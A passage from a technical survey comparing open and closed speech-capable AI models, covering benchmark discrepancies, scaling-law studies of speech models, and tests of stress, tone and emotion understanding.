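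These experiments cover only open models, but *MedMosaic* (2026), a benchmark of medical audio, includes a similar test of a closed one. Without audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 38.1% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 30.8%. With audio, they scored 60.5% and 42.8%. The gap grew from 7 points to 18, so Gemini gained considerably more from the recordings. If that pattern holds elsewhere, questions that a model can answer from text make open and closed systems look closer than they are.

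### Why published scores disagree

Even a model with fixed, public weights can score very differently on the same test. Qwen2-Audio scores 63.9% on MMAU test-mini according to Foo and colleagues, 49.2% in *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* and 45.2% according to Chen and colleagues. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), it scores 24.1% when prompted to reason step by step and 13.2% otherwise. The papers may have used different releases of the model, and MMAU has gone through revisions, but neither seems likely to explain a 50-point range.

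Some of this comes from how responses are scored. With the free prompt in *Beyond Accuracy*, 56% of Qwen2-Audio's responses contained no recognisable answer. Foo and colleagues checked 185 responses whose format made them hard to score. A judge model matched the human grades on 97.2% of them, while the official text-matching programs matched the human grades on 26.0%.

This also affects closed models. *Empowering Long-form Omni-modal Understanding with Robust Audio Perception* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 71.8% on MMAU. *Beyond Accuracy* puts it at 44.5% with the free prompt and reports that 35% of questions went unanswered. If unanswered questions counted as wrong, Gemini was right on about 68% of those it answered, which is close to 71.8%. An open model that scores above Gemini's 44.5% may simply be better at putting its answer in the expected form.

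A closed model may also have trouble with a particular kind of input, such as several audio clips at once. On MMAU-Pro's multi-clip questions, *AudioRSI* reports 37.9% for its own open model and 21.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random guessing gets 25.2%, so Gemini's score probably reflects a problem handling multiple clips. The Gemini figure comes from the original benchmark paper, and *AudioRSI* warns that such comparisons mix results from different test procedures.

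Averages with the same name can cover different questions. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) reports MMAU-Pro results only for clips shorter than a minute, which excludes the long recordings that distinguish this benchmark from others. On VoiceBench, Kimi-Audio averages 76.91 across nine subsets in the ranking and 70.26 across eleven subsets in runs by ConvexLLM's developers, who also used a newer judge model.

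Scores for closed systems are also harder to check, because a developer can change or withdraw the model behind a name. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-4o's audio model 54.3% on Big Bench Audio, while Xiaomi lists 70.2% and Ultravox lists 82.8%. Reports often give only the product name, not the version. Researchers who doubt an open model's score can download the weights and repeat the test, but they may be unable to repeat it on an old version of GPT-4o.

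### VoiceAssistant-Eval

Running many models through one procedure avoids some of these problems. *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 open models and GPT-4o-Audio on a new benchmark of 10,497 items in 13 tasks. All the requests are spoken, and the model has to reply aloud. In one conversation, the user describes the relative heights of several people over a few turns and asks each time who is tallest.

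The score multiplies three parts, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \text{content} \times \text{naturalness} \times \text{consistency}$$

*VoiceAssistant-Eval* uses a judge model to grade the content, another program to rate how natural the speech sounds, and a consistency score for how closely the spoken words match the tested model's text. Role-play items add a fourth factor for similarity to a target voice. A later version includes a Gemini model from September 2025.

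| Task | Best open model | Its score | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini Live 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening: general | Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 31.5 | 38.6 | 28.9 |
| Listening: music | Step-Audio 2 mini | 31.5 | 35.4 | 28.6 |
| Listening: sound | Step-Audio 2 mini | 52.0 | 47.7 | 40.4 |
| Listening: speech | Step-Audio 2 mini | 46.5 | 37.4 | 39.4 |
| General assistance | LLaMA-Omni2-32B | 51.5 | 62.7 | 46.9 |
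| Emotion | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 33.6 | 32.5 | 33.5 |
| Following instructions | LLaMA-Omni2-32B | 33.5 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| Several turns | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 55.7 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Reasoning | LLaMA-Omni2-32B | 50.5 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| Robustness | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 38.6 | 54.7 | 35.8 |
| Role-play | Step-Audio (130B) | 12.9 | 13.7 | 8.5 |
| Safety | Freeze-Omni | 79.8 | 74.5 | 80.0 |
| Questions about images | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.3 | – | 46.2 |

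Wang and colleagues conclude that proprietary models don't always outperform open ones. GPT-4o-Audio trails the best open model on 4 of the 12 tasks it was tested on, and Gemini trails on 8 of 13. But the best open model is picked from 21 separately for each task, so someone who has to choose one open model won't get all of those scores. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which had the highest speaking average of the open models, trails GPT-4o-Audio on all 12 tasks.

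Multiplying the component scores also narrows the gap in content. On the speaking tasks, GPT-4o-Audio scored 67.8 for content and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 49.9, a difference of 18 points. The final scores differed by 10 points because Qwen's speech was more natural and its consistency slightly better.

GPT-4o-Audio's biggest leads are in robustness, reasoning, general assistance and following instructions, and it trails on recognising sounds and understanding speech. This pattern counts somewhat against the idea that closed systems have a hidden advantage in listening. Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o-Audio's lead mainly to its text backbone. That is plausible for reasoning, but the benchmark does not test the backbone separately from the rest of GPT-4o.

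The LLaMA-Omni2 family of open models fits the same explanation. From 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its average speaking score rises from 8.3 to 39.4, but its average listening score rises only from 7.9 to 16.0. Step-Audio 2 mini, with about 8 billion parameters, scores 40.1 on listening.

The grading seems reliable for the responses that the team checked, since people agreed with the judge model on 96.1% of 1,050 sampled responses. But all of those responses came from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, so the check can't show whether the judge is equally accurate on closed models. The naturalness rating also doesn't measure whether the delivery suits the situation, so a cheerful reply to bad news could get full marks.

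### What equal scores establish

A saturated test can still show parity on what it measures. The VoiceBench results show that an open model with a strong text backbone can answer a clearly spoken request in text about as well as GPT-4o. Early voice models such as Mini-Omni, which scored 30.42, did far worse. The result applies directly to the many uses in which the words carry nearly all the meaning, such as asking for a recipe or a train time.

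Models with similar scores on a saturated test can differ widely on tasks it leaves out. Artificial Analysis also runs 𝜏-Voice, in which a model has to use software tools to complete a simulated caller's request. Nine models that scored above 96% on Big Bench Audio ranged from 35.9% to 82.8% on 𝜏-Voice. GPT-Live-1 with Astra scored 74.5% on 𝜏-Voice and Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus scored 54.6%, although Qwen was 9 points ahead on Big Bench Audio's reasoning puzzles. GPT-Live-1 had extra instructions to delegate work to its backend, which may explain part of its lead.

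People's preferences also show a gap, though a moderate one. VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown* (2026) reports rankings from blind votes, in which users speak a request and choose between two written replies. In March 2026 Gemini 3 Pro led with 1073 points, and the open model Qwen3-Omni had 1000. If the points follow the usual Elo formula, users would prefer Gemini's reply to Qwen3-Omni's about 60% of the time. OpenAI's GPT Realtime, a well-known closed system, scored below Qwen3-Omni, with 875.

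## What scaling laws predict for larger speech models

Scaling laws offer an indirect way to estimate how much of a closed system's ability comes from its size, which benchmarks can't show because they compare finished systems. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting the next token, from its size and training data. Researchers fit the formula to results from a range of small models, then extrapolate to larger ones. If speech abilities improve smoothly and the formula keeps working, a team with open models of a few billion parameters could estimate what a model 50 times larger would do without access to one.

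### The loss formula

The most widely used formula comes from a 2022 study of text models by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as Chinchilla:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because speech is partly unpredictable. For example, no model could reliably predict whether a speaker will say "sofa" or "couch". The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, while the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. A tenfold increase in $N$ or $D$ leaves 56% of the corresponding term if its exponent is 0.25, and 32% if it is 0.5.

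Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute $C$ is about $6ND$. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Minimising the loss under that constraint gives the best split:

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

A high data exponent favours a bigger model because the data term shrinks quickly with only a little more data. Most of the extra compute should therefore go to making the model bigger, since the size term shrinks more slowly.

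### Learning language from speech alone

Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, fitted this formula to more than 50 models that learned from speech tokens alone, without transcripts or a text-trained backbone. The models had 20 million to 823 million parameters. Their training data totaled about 160,000 hours of English speech, nearly half of it synthetic readings of short stories. The fitted exponents were 0.25 for model size and 0.24 for data, compared with 0.35 for both in an earlier study of text models.

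To see what this meant for language ability, Cuervo and Marxer checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a spoken pair than to the ungrammatical one. They also used two tests of whether a model assigns a higher probability to the right ending of a four-sentence story than to a wrong one. In Topic Cloze the wrong ending comes from an unrelated story, and in Story Cloze it is on topic but makes less sense. They compared the results with those of Pythia text models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, on written versions of the tests.

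On the grammar test, accuracy grew in proportion to $C^{0.066}$ for text models and $C^{0.021}$ for speech models, where $C$ is compute. Ten times the compute would raise a text model from 60% to about 70%, but a speech model only from 60% to 63%. To match the text model's gain, the speech model would need $10^{0.066/0.021}$, or about 1,400, times the compute. This is the basis for the claim that linguistic ability grows "up to three orders of magnitude more slowly" in speech models. The speech model would need about 500 times the compute to match the text model's gain on Story Cloze, and 36 times on Topic Cloze.

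These figures compare rates of growth, so the extra compute a speech model needs isn't a fixed multiple. On the grammar test, a speech model would need almost two million times its original compute to match what a text model gains from a hundredfold increase, if the trend held that far. It probably wouldn't, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Cuervo and Marxer consider their extrapolations optimistic for speech, partly because scores level off and partly because the Pythia models weren't trained in the most efficient way.

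If this is right, recorded speech is a very inefficient source of grammar and common sense. But most voice assistants get those from a text-trained backbone, so the result is weak evidence about how assistants improve with scale.

### Mixing text into speech training

Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, studied models closer to current assistants. They started from text models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and trained them on passages that switch between writing and speech. A passage might begin with "the cat" in text, continue with speech tokens for "sat on" and end with "the mat" in text. A third of the training mixture was speech alone and another third was text alone.

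The main experiment used models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, with compute budgets from $2.1 \times 10^{18}$ to $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Maimon and colleagues compared different sizes at the same budget. They didn't fit the loss formula, because they had few model sizes and because starting from text-trained models complicates the effect of adding tokens. At the highest budget, the best choice was the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4.2 billion tokens. Under Cuervo and Marxer's formula, it would have been a model with 463 million parameters trained on 72 billion tokens.

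They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens, which took about 1.7 times the compute of Cuervo and Marxer's best model. Under the speech-only trends, the extra compute should have added about a point or less on each story test. The model scored 66.7% on Story Cloze and 88.3% on Topic Cloze, both 10 points higher than the speech-only model. Its grammar score was slightly lower, at 59.8% against 61.3%.

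Much of this gain comes from the compute used to train the original text model, which Maimon and colleagues reasonably leave out of the comparison because anyone can download the model. The effect of size is also hard to isolate in their experiment, because the 7-billion-parameter model started with better text abilities as well as more capacity. The quality of the text model clearly mattered. Speech models built on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did better than those built on some text models three times as large, and a weak text model with 125 million parameters gained almost nothing from mixing in text.

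A developer who builds a closed system from a strong private text model could get a better speech model from the same audio than a scaling law fitted to open models predicts. Experiments on small speech models can't show this advantage unless those models start from comparably good text models.

### SODA

The SODA models differ from both of these groups because they start from random weights and model the sound of speech as well as its content. Each second of audio becomes 100 tokens, of which one in eight mainly carries what the speaker says and the rest carry acoustic detail. Transcripts appear before or after the speech they match.

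Before training the final models, Manakul and colleagues trained 64 smaller ones, with 77 million to 4.2 billion parameters, at seven compute budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations. At each budget, they trained larger models on less data and smaller models on more. The highest budget, for example, is enough to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, or a model half that size on twice as many tokens. They fitted a curve to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point as the best combination of model size and data. The best model size grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.367}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{0.579}$, so data should grow faster than model size.

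They also fitted the loss formula to all 64 results:

$$L = 3.169 + \frac{215{,}886}{N^{0.684}} + \frac{4{,}750}{D^{0.439}}$$

This gives a similar split, with exponents of 0.391 for size and 0.609 for data.

The four final SODA models tested the formula. The largest, with 4 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, used $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, over 40 times the highest budget in the sweep. The formula predicts a loss of about 3.26 for this model, only 0.09 above the estimated minimum of 3.169. All four models had a lower loss than predicted. Manakul and colleagues suggest that the true minimum may be lower than their estimate, or that the exponents become more favourable at larger scales. The final models also trained on repeated audio, which usually teaches a model less than new audio, so the formula probably overestimates loss by even more than this comparison suggests.

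Extrapolating from the small SODA models correctly predicted that larger ones would improve, but not by how much. This was also an easy case, since the models shared a design, a tokenizer and most of their data. Predicting a closed system's performance from open models would involve differences in all three at once.

Manakul and colleagues also tested whether it helps to start from a text-trained model. At 1.7 billion parameters, a version that started from Qwen3 scored 79.2% on a written vocabulary test, while the version trained from scratch scored 74.7% and never caught up. But the Qwen3 version got 17.3% of words wrong in transcription, compared with 7.0% for the one trained from scratch. The two did about equally well at noticing acoustic inconsistencies. Each version was trained only once, and the Qwen3 version's training was unstable, so better settings might have reduced its transcription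 errors. The vocabulary result fits Maimon and colleagues' finding that text training helps with language, and the acoustic result suggests that it doesn't help with the sound of a voice.

### A law for text, images and audio together

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 268 training runs of mixture-of-experts models. The models had 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters, and each run used up to 150 billion tokens, of which at most 25 billion were audio. For text, the exponents for model size and data were both 0.34, close to those in earlier studies. For audio, the size exponent was 0.32 and the data exponent was 0.52.

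Giving an audio model ten times the parameters would multiply the size term in its predicted loss by $10^{-0.32}$, leaving about 48% of it. Ten times the data would multiply the data term by $10^{-0.52}$, leaving about 30%. Adding parameters could still reduce the loss more, because the size term may be much larger than the data term.

Now suppose the developer has 100 times the compute and can expand both. The best split is

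$$100^{0.52/(0.32+0.52)} \approx 17 \text{ times the parameters}, \qquad 100^{0.32/(0.32+0.52)} \approx 5.8 \text{ times the tokens}.$$

Each term then falls to about 40% of its previous value. The minimum loss $E$, which Khandelwal and colleagues estimate at 4.36 for their audio tokens, doesn't change. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore removes about 60% of the loss that scaling could remove, assuming the original model was also well balanced.

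Their full formula adjusts $N$ and $D$ for what else the model learns. The more text and images in the mixture, the smaller the model effectively is for audio:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{-1.87\,(1-h)}$$

Here $h$ is audio's share of the training tokens. If audio makes up 10% of the mixture, the model's effective size for audio is about 19% of its real size, so an 8.3-billion-parameter model would predict audio about as well as a 1.6-billion-parameter audio-only model, other things being equal. The corresponding figure for text is 66%. If audio is a small part of its training, a very large general-purpose model might therefore have a smaller lead on audio than its size suggests.

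Repeating audio doesn't help for long. The third pass through the same recordings is worth about 43% of a pass through new ones, and according to the fit, no number of repeats can help more than 1.76 passes through the same amount of new audio. This makes large private collections of speech more valuable, since teams without them can't fully compensate by training longer. The mixture-of-experts design may explain some of the decline, because other research has found that such models overfit more to repeated data.

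### Why the studies recommend different splits

The table shows how each fitted formula would divide a hundredfold increase in compute. The compute ranges for Cuervo and Marxer and for Khandelwal and colleagues are estimates based on their model sizes and token counts. These estimates count only the active parameters of the mixture-of-experts models.

| Study | Parameters | Compute (operations) | Size exponent | Data exponent | Increase in parameters | Increase in tokens |
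|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuervo and Marxer | 20M–823M | $5 \times 10^{15}$–$4 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.25 | 0.24 | 9.5× | 10.5× |
| Maimon and colleagues | 0.5B–7B | $2 \times 10^{18}$–$7 \times 10^{20}$ | – | – | Favours size | – |
| Manakul and colleagues | 77M–4.2B | $3 \times 10^{18}$–$3 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.68 | 0.44 | 6.1× | 16.5× |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 457M–8.3B | $8 \times 10^{18}$–$2 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.32 | 0.52 | 17× | 5.8× |

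SODA's formula and the October 2026 one lead to nearly opposite recommendations. Khandelwal and colleagues offer two possible reasons: their models are mixtures of experts while SODA's are dense, and their filtered recordings may contain more information per token. The second reason agrees with Manakul and colleagues' explanation that SODA needs so much data because it uses 100 tokens per second of audio, each carrying little information. Khandelwal and colleagues' tokenizer produces 40 per second.

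The number of tokens per second can't be the whole explanation. If it were, Cuervo and Marxer's formula should favour model size most strongly, because their tokenizer starts from only 25 frames a second, but it favours an even split between model size and training data. Their tokens also discard most acoustic detail, so the comparison is less direct.

The audio exponents may simply be too uncertain to settle the question. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted their formula to random subsets containing 90% of the runs, the audio data exponent averaged 0.524 with a standard deviation of 0.173. If the exponent were one standard deviation lower, at 0.35, the best split would be almost even.

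The range of model sizes matters even more. The formula gave an implausibly high audio size exponent of 4.25 when fitted only to the two smallest models. The exponent fell to 1.42 with three model sizes, 0.57 with four and 0.28 with five. The three-size fit implies that the best model size grows as $C^{0.37}$, nearly the same as SODA's result, whereas the fit to all six sizes gives $C^{0.62}$. Adding larger models of the same design therefore reversed the recommendation. SODA's dense models might show a similar reversal at larger sizes, though no one has tested this.

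Predictions of the loss were more stable than the exponents. Formulas fitted to the two smallest sizes missed the audio loss of the largest model by up to 8.3%, and those fitted to five sizes missed by up to 2.0%. SODA's formula predicts that the loss falls by only 14% between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, so an 8% error is more than half of the predicted improvement from making the model 30 times larger.

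### Speech recognition from 0.25 to 18 billion parameters

In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured task errors rather than loss. They trained 13 open models to transcribe and translate speech in 150 languages. The models have 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, were trained on 11,000 to 360,000 hours of audio, and produce only text.

Transcription errors fell smoothly as models grew. Across six English tests, the average share of words transcribed wrongly dropped from 12.1% at 0.25 billion parameters to 6.3% at 9 billion. When fitted to each language separately, a simple power law in model size explained about 95% of the variation in error rates. The average error rate on the 50 languages with the least training data also fell, from 59% at 1 billion parameters to 45% at 9 billion.

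The gains were small at the top of the range. When the model doubled in size from 9 to 18 billion parameters, the error rate stayed at 4.8% on a Mandarin test and rose from 1.9% to 2.0% on clean English audiobooks. Open models may already be large enough to transcribe clear speech in well-covered languages nearly as accurately as possible.

The amount of data was a much weaker predictor, explaining only about half of the differences between languages. With the model fixed at 1 billion parameters, adding more audio of the same kind soon stopped helping in many languages. Results in Korean, Polish and Dutch improved considerably when Chen and colleagues added recordings from YouTube, a new source. Some hours of audio evidently help more than others, which a formula with a single $D$ can't capture.

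Translation is the closest example of an ability that small models lack. The smallest model produced unintelligible output when translating English into 9 of 15 languages, while the 9-billion-parameter model worked reasonably well for 12. "Unintelligible" means a score below 5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Chen and colleagues found that BLEU also follows a power law in model size, so steady improvement can look like a sudden new ability when the score passes 5. For German, the score rose from 16.6 at 1 billion parameters to 28.9 at 9 billion. Increasing model size also didn't make up for missing data. Translation from Japanese, which had one hour of training audio, barely improved in larger models.

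Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim about learning from examples in the prompt, reporting several abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack. This is some evidence that tests on small models can miss abilities that appear in larger ones. But the largest OWLS model has 18 billion parameters and public weights, so these abilities don't require the scale of a leading closed system.

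### How far the laws reach

Even some open models lie far outside the fitted range. MiMo-Audio's 7-billion-parameter backbone processed 7.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That is 1,000 times the highest budget in SODA's sweep and over 100 times the compute of the largest run behind the October 2026 formula. Developers of leading closed systems don't disclose their compute, but it is presumably higher. Khandelwal and colleagues accurately predicted the losses of a 12.6-billion-parameter model, but leave tests well above 10 billion active parameters or 1 trillion tokens to future work.

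The gap in audio hours is similar. None of these studies used more than about 360,000 hours of distinct recordings, so they can't rule out an abrupt change after many millions of hours, like the one Xiaomi reported for MiMo-Audio.

Even a perfect prediction of loss might be little help in predicting a particular ability. Among the 64 small SODA models, those with lower loss almost always transcribed better. But accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stayed at the chance level of 25% as loss fell from 4.0 to 3.6, then rose to 32% as loss fell to 3.4. Someone who had trained only the weaker models would have had no sign that accuracy would improve.

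A model with lower loss can also perform worse. Maimon and colleagues found that adding synthetic stories to the training data slightly raised the loss on real speech, from 1.961 to 1.983, but improved Story Cloze accuracy from 54.9% to 59.8%. When Cuervo and Marxer merged common sequences of speech tokens into longer units, the loss still fell steadily with more compute, but Story Cloze accuracy didn't seem to improve.

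Lower loss is a particularly doubtful sign that a model handles tone better, because loss is an average over every token. Whether a speaker sounds hurt or amused may affect relatively few predictions, while background hiss and room echo affect many, so a model could lower its loss a good deal by predicting hiss better. Cuervo and Marxer's tokens also remove much of the tone before training starts, so a lower loss on them can't show that a model handles tone better.

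The closest these studies come to testing tone is SODA's score for noticing acoustic inconsistencies. The score hardly differed between the smallest final model and the largest, which was 30 times the size. Among the small models, it rose only from 68.5% to 70.5% as the loss fell from 4.0 to 3.4. Changing the tokens had a bigger effect than increasing the size of the final models. In a separate experiment at a fixed budget, adding acoustic tokens to the content tokens raised the score from 67.3% to 70.1%, but accuracy on spoken grammar fell from 58.6% to 50.9%, close to chance. Llama-Mimi, another family of open speech models, scored higher on acoustic consistency, but its 8-billion-parameter version (73.2%) did no better than its 1.3-billion-parameter version (73.6%).

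## Whether understanding tone and emotion depends on scale

Researchers can learn little from scaling laws about how well a model handles tone, so they have to test it directly. Most benchmarks test only whether a model can name an emotion when asked, but noticing the emotion unasked and changing the reply because of it are separate abilities. For example, if a user says "I've finished the report" in an exhausted voice, an assistant may correctly answer "tired" when asked how the speaker sounds, yet not notice the tiredness without being asked. Even if it does notice, it might still congratulate the user brightly and ask what's next.

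### The same sentence with different stress

*StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) uses sentences whose meaning depends on which word the speaker stresses. For example, in "I asked you to call her yesterday", stressing "call" implies that the listener should have phoned rather than, say, texted, while stressing "yesterday" implies a complaint that the listener called too late.

A model that only transcribes gets the same seven words from both recordings. If it has to choose between the two meanings, it will give the same answer for both and get one wrong. In a conversation, it might apologise for not calling at all, which addresses neither complaint.

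The benchmark has 218 recordings of 101 sentences, all by one actor. For each recording, the model chooses between two possible meanings, so guessing scores 50%. Yosha and colleagues also ran a version that adds a written transcript and a list of the stressed words to the recording, so the model only has to work out what the emphasis implies. In a separate test, the model lists the words the speaker stressed. The last column gives its F1 score, which penalises both missed words and words wrongly listed.

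| Model | Weights | Meaning, from audio | Meaning, stressed words supplied | Finding the stressed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 77.5 | 98.1 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o audio | Closed | 68.8 | 87.1 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Open | 64.6 | 84.8 | 46.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Open | 56.8 | 66.0 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Open | 53.2 | 60.5 | 33.1 |
| StresSLM | Open | 86.2 | 83.4 | 86.9 |
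| People | – | 92.6 | – | – |

Gemini beat Qwen3-Omni by 13 points, but it was hardly better at finding the stressed words, and its lead was just as large when the test supplied those words. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from working out what the emphasis implies. A stronger backbone would explain that. GPT-4o's 4-point lead over Qwen3-Omni is too small to mean much with 218 recordings. On a second set of 202 recordings by four speakers, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Omni tied at 64.8%.

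Yosha and colleagues made StresSLM by fine-tuning Qwen2-Audio on about 4,400 synthetic recordings, using a single GPU. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from 53% to 86%, well above both closed models, and barely changed its size. A variant with a frozen audio encoder still reached 78%, so the encoder's output must already have carried much of the information about stress, but the rest of the model hadn't learned to use it.

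The training questions had the same format as the test, so some of the gain may come from familiarity. But StresSLM also scored 3.70 out of 5, close to Gemini's 3.82, when it had to explain the speaker's intention in its own words. Its training data came from closed systems, as GPT-4o wrote the sentences and OpenAI's speech synthesiser voiced them.

Even a cascade can handle stress if its recogniser marks the stressed words. One such recogniser, followed by the text version of GPT-4o, scored 83.4%, which is 15 points more than GPT-4o scored when given the audio directly.

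### When the words and the voice disagree

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests emotion recognition with 7,939 multiple-choice questions. In the largest group, actors say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones. In a second group, the words and the voice express the same emotion. Another 381 questions use sarcastic or ironic speech, in which the words and the voice conflict, and 975 use sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs. The table gives accuracy from audio alone, except in the second row, where the model also received a transcript.

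| Condition | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Random guess | Always the commonest emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 34.0 | 29.3 | 25.6 | 34.9 | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| Neutral words, with transcript | 19.8 | 25.3 | 24.6 | 41.7 | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| Matching words | 36.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 | 37.6 | 6.7 | 26.5 |
| Conflicting words | 38.5 | 37.4 | 35.8 | 36.9 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
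| No words | 22.7 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 12.5 | 32.6 |

Given only audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched Qwen2.5-Omni on neutral sentences and scored below both open models on laughs and sighs. On speech whose words and tone conflicted, and on sounds without words, always guessing the most common emotion would have scored higher than all four models. The results don't include human scores, so they don't show whether people would also find some of the recordings hard.

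Gemini 2.5 Pro has a clear advantage in one row, where adding a neutral transcript raised its score by 7 points and lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's by 14. Chen and colleagues found that models tend to answer "neutral" when the words are neutral, and the transcript seems to have strengthened this tendency in Qwen2.5-Omni. Gemini was apparently better at taking the voice into account when text was also available. This difference concerns how a model combines evidence more than how well it recognises tone.

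Some of the difficulty may arise before the sound reaches the backbone, in which case a larger backbone wouldn't help. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) reports that existing methods lose accuracy when tone and words conflict. The tested methods include the audio encoders of Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni.

The closed models in these tests are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones such as GPT-Live-1 may do better. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more recent one, OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5. In one experiment, gpt-audio-1.5 and the text-only gpt-5.2 received identical transcripts, without sound, and were about equally accurate at naming emotions. But on one collection of recordings, gpt-audio-1.5's errors varied with how strongly the words and the voice disagreed, even though it had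 received only the words, while gpt-5.2's errors did not. Researchers who measure reliance on words by comparing gpt-audio-1.5 on recordings with gpt-5.2 on transcripts could therefore mistake a difference between the models for an effect of the sound.

### Larger and smaller models of one family

Comparing two sizes of the same model tests the effect of scale more cleanly than comparing an open model with a closed one. *MMSU* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes such a pair. Its benchmark (not the VoiceBench subset of the same name) has 5,000 four-option questions, mostly using real recordings. Some questions require only perception, such as identifying an emotion or an intonation pattern. Others require the model to reason about what it hears, such as detecting sarcasm. In the table, "Tone and speaker" covers emotion, pitch, speed, age, gender and similar traits.

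| Model | Perceiving tone and speaker | Perceiving pronunciation and intonation | Reasoning from tone and speaker | Reasoning from meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 39.2 | 38.7 | 41.2 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 39.4 | 37.3 | 48.4 | 88.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 35.7 | 42.3 | 55.2 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.2 | 53.6 | 46.3 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 21.4 | 41.6 | 26.3 | 80.8 |
| People | 92.9 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 82.2 |
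| Random guess | 26.1 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 23.8 |

More than doubling Qwen2.5-Omni's size did not change how well it perceived tone and speaker traits, and slightly lowered its score for pronunciation and intonation. Both reasoning scores rose by about 7 points. The rise in reasoning from tone is less certain because it is based on 335 questions, but the pattern fits the results for ConvexLLM and LLaMA-Omni2, where larger backbones improved reasoning far more than listening.

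Comparing models with 3 and 7 billion parameters can't rule out a change at several hundred billion. Still, if size were the main obstacle, one would expect the larger model to do at least slightly better, since both scored more than 50 points below people and had room to improve.

Changes in training seem to matter more than size. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), models had to name one of seven speaking styles, such as whispering or laughing. Qwen2-Audio got 19.7% right, not far above the 14.3% expected from guessing, and labelled six of the seven styles "angry" or "disgusted". Qwen2.5-Omni, a newer model of similar size from the same developer, got 53.7%. Its mistakes were also more sensible. For instance, it called sad speech "sleepy", which fits the low energy and slow pace of a sad voice.

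Results for Google's models are mixed. Google doesn't publish their sizes, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is presumably larger than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pro scored 9 points higher than Flash on Chen and colleagues' neutral sentences but 2 points lower on laughs and sighs.

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 53.6% on pronunciation and intonation, while the best open model, the 10-billion-parameter MERaLiON2, scored 44.9%. This is the best evidence that a closed system detects something open models miss. But Gemini 1.5 Pro trailed several open models on tone and speaker traits, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 41.3% on pronunciation and intonation.

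### Refusals that look like inability

GPT-4o-Audio scored 21.4% on perceiving tone and speaker traits, which is below chance and suggests that poor perception isn't the only cause. A closed assistant may refuse by policy to judge a speaker's emotion, age or identity. Benchmarks usually count refusals as wrong answers, so their scores don't distinguish refusal from inability.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o describes such a policy. The company trained the model to refuse to infer traits that a recording alone couldn't establish, such as race, occupation, intelligence or gender identity. It trained the model to hedge about traits that a voice might reveal, such as accent or nationality. If asked about an accent, for example, GPT-4o is supposed to say that the speaker sounds British "based on the audio". Neither category includes emotion among its examples.

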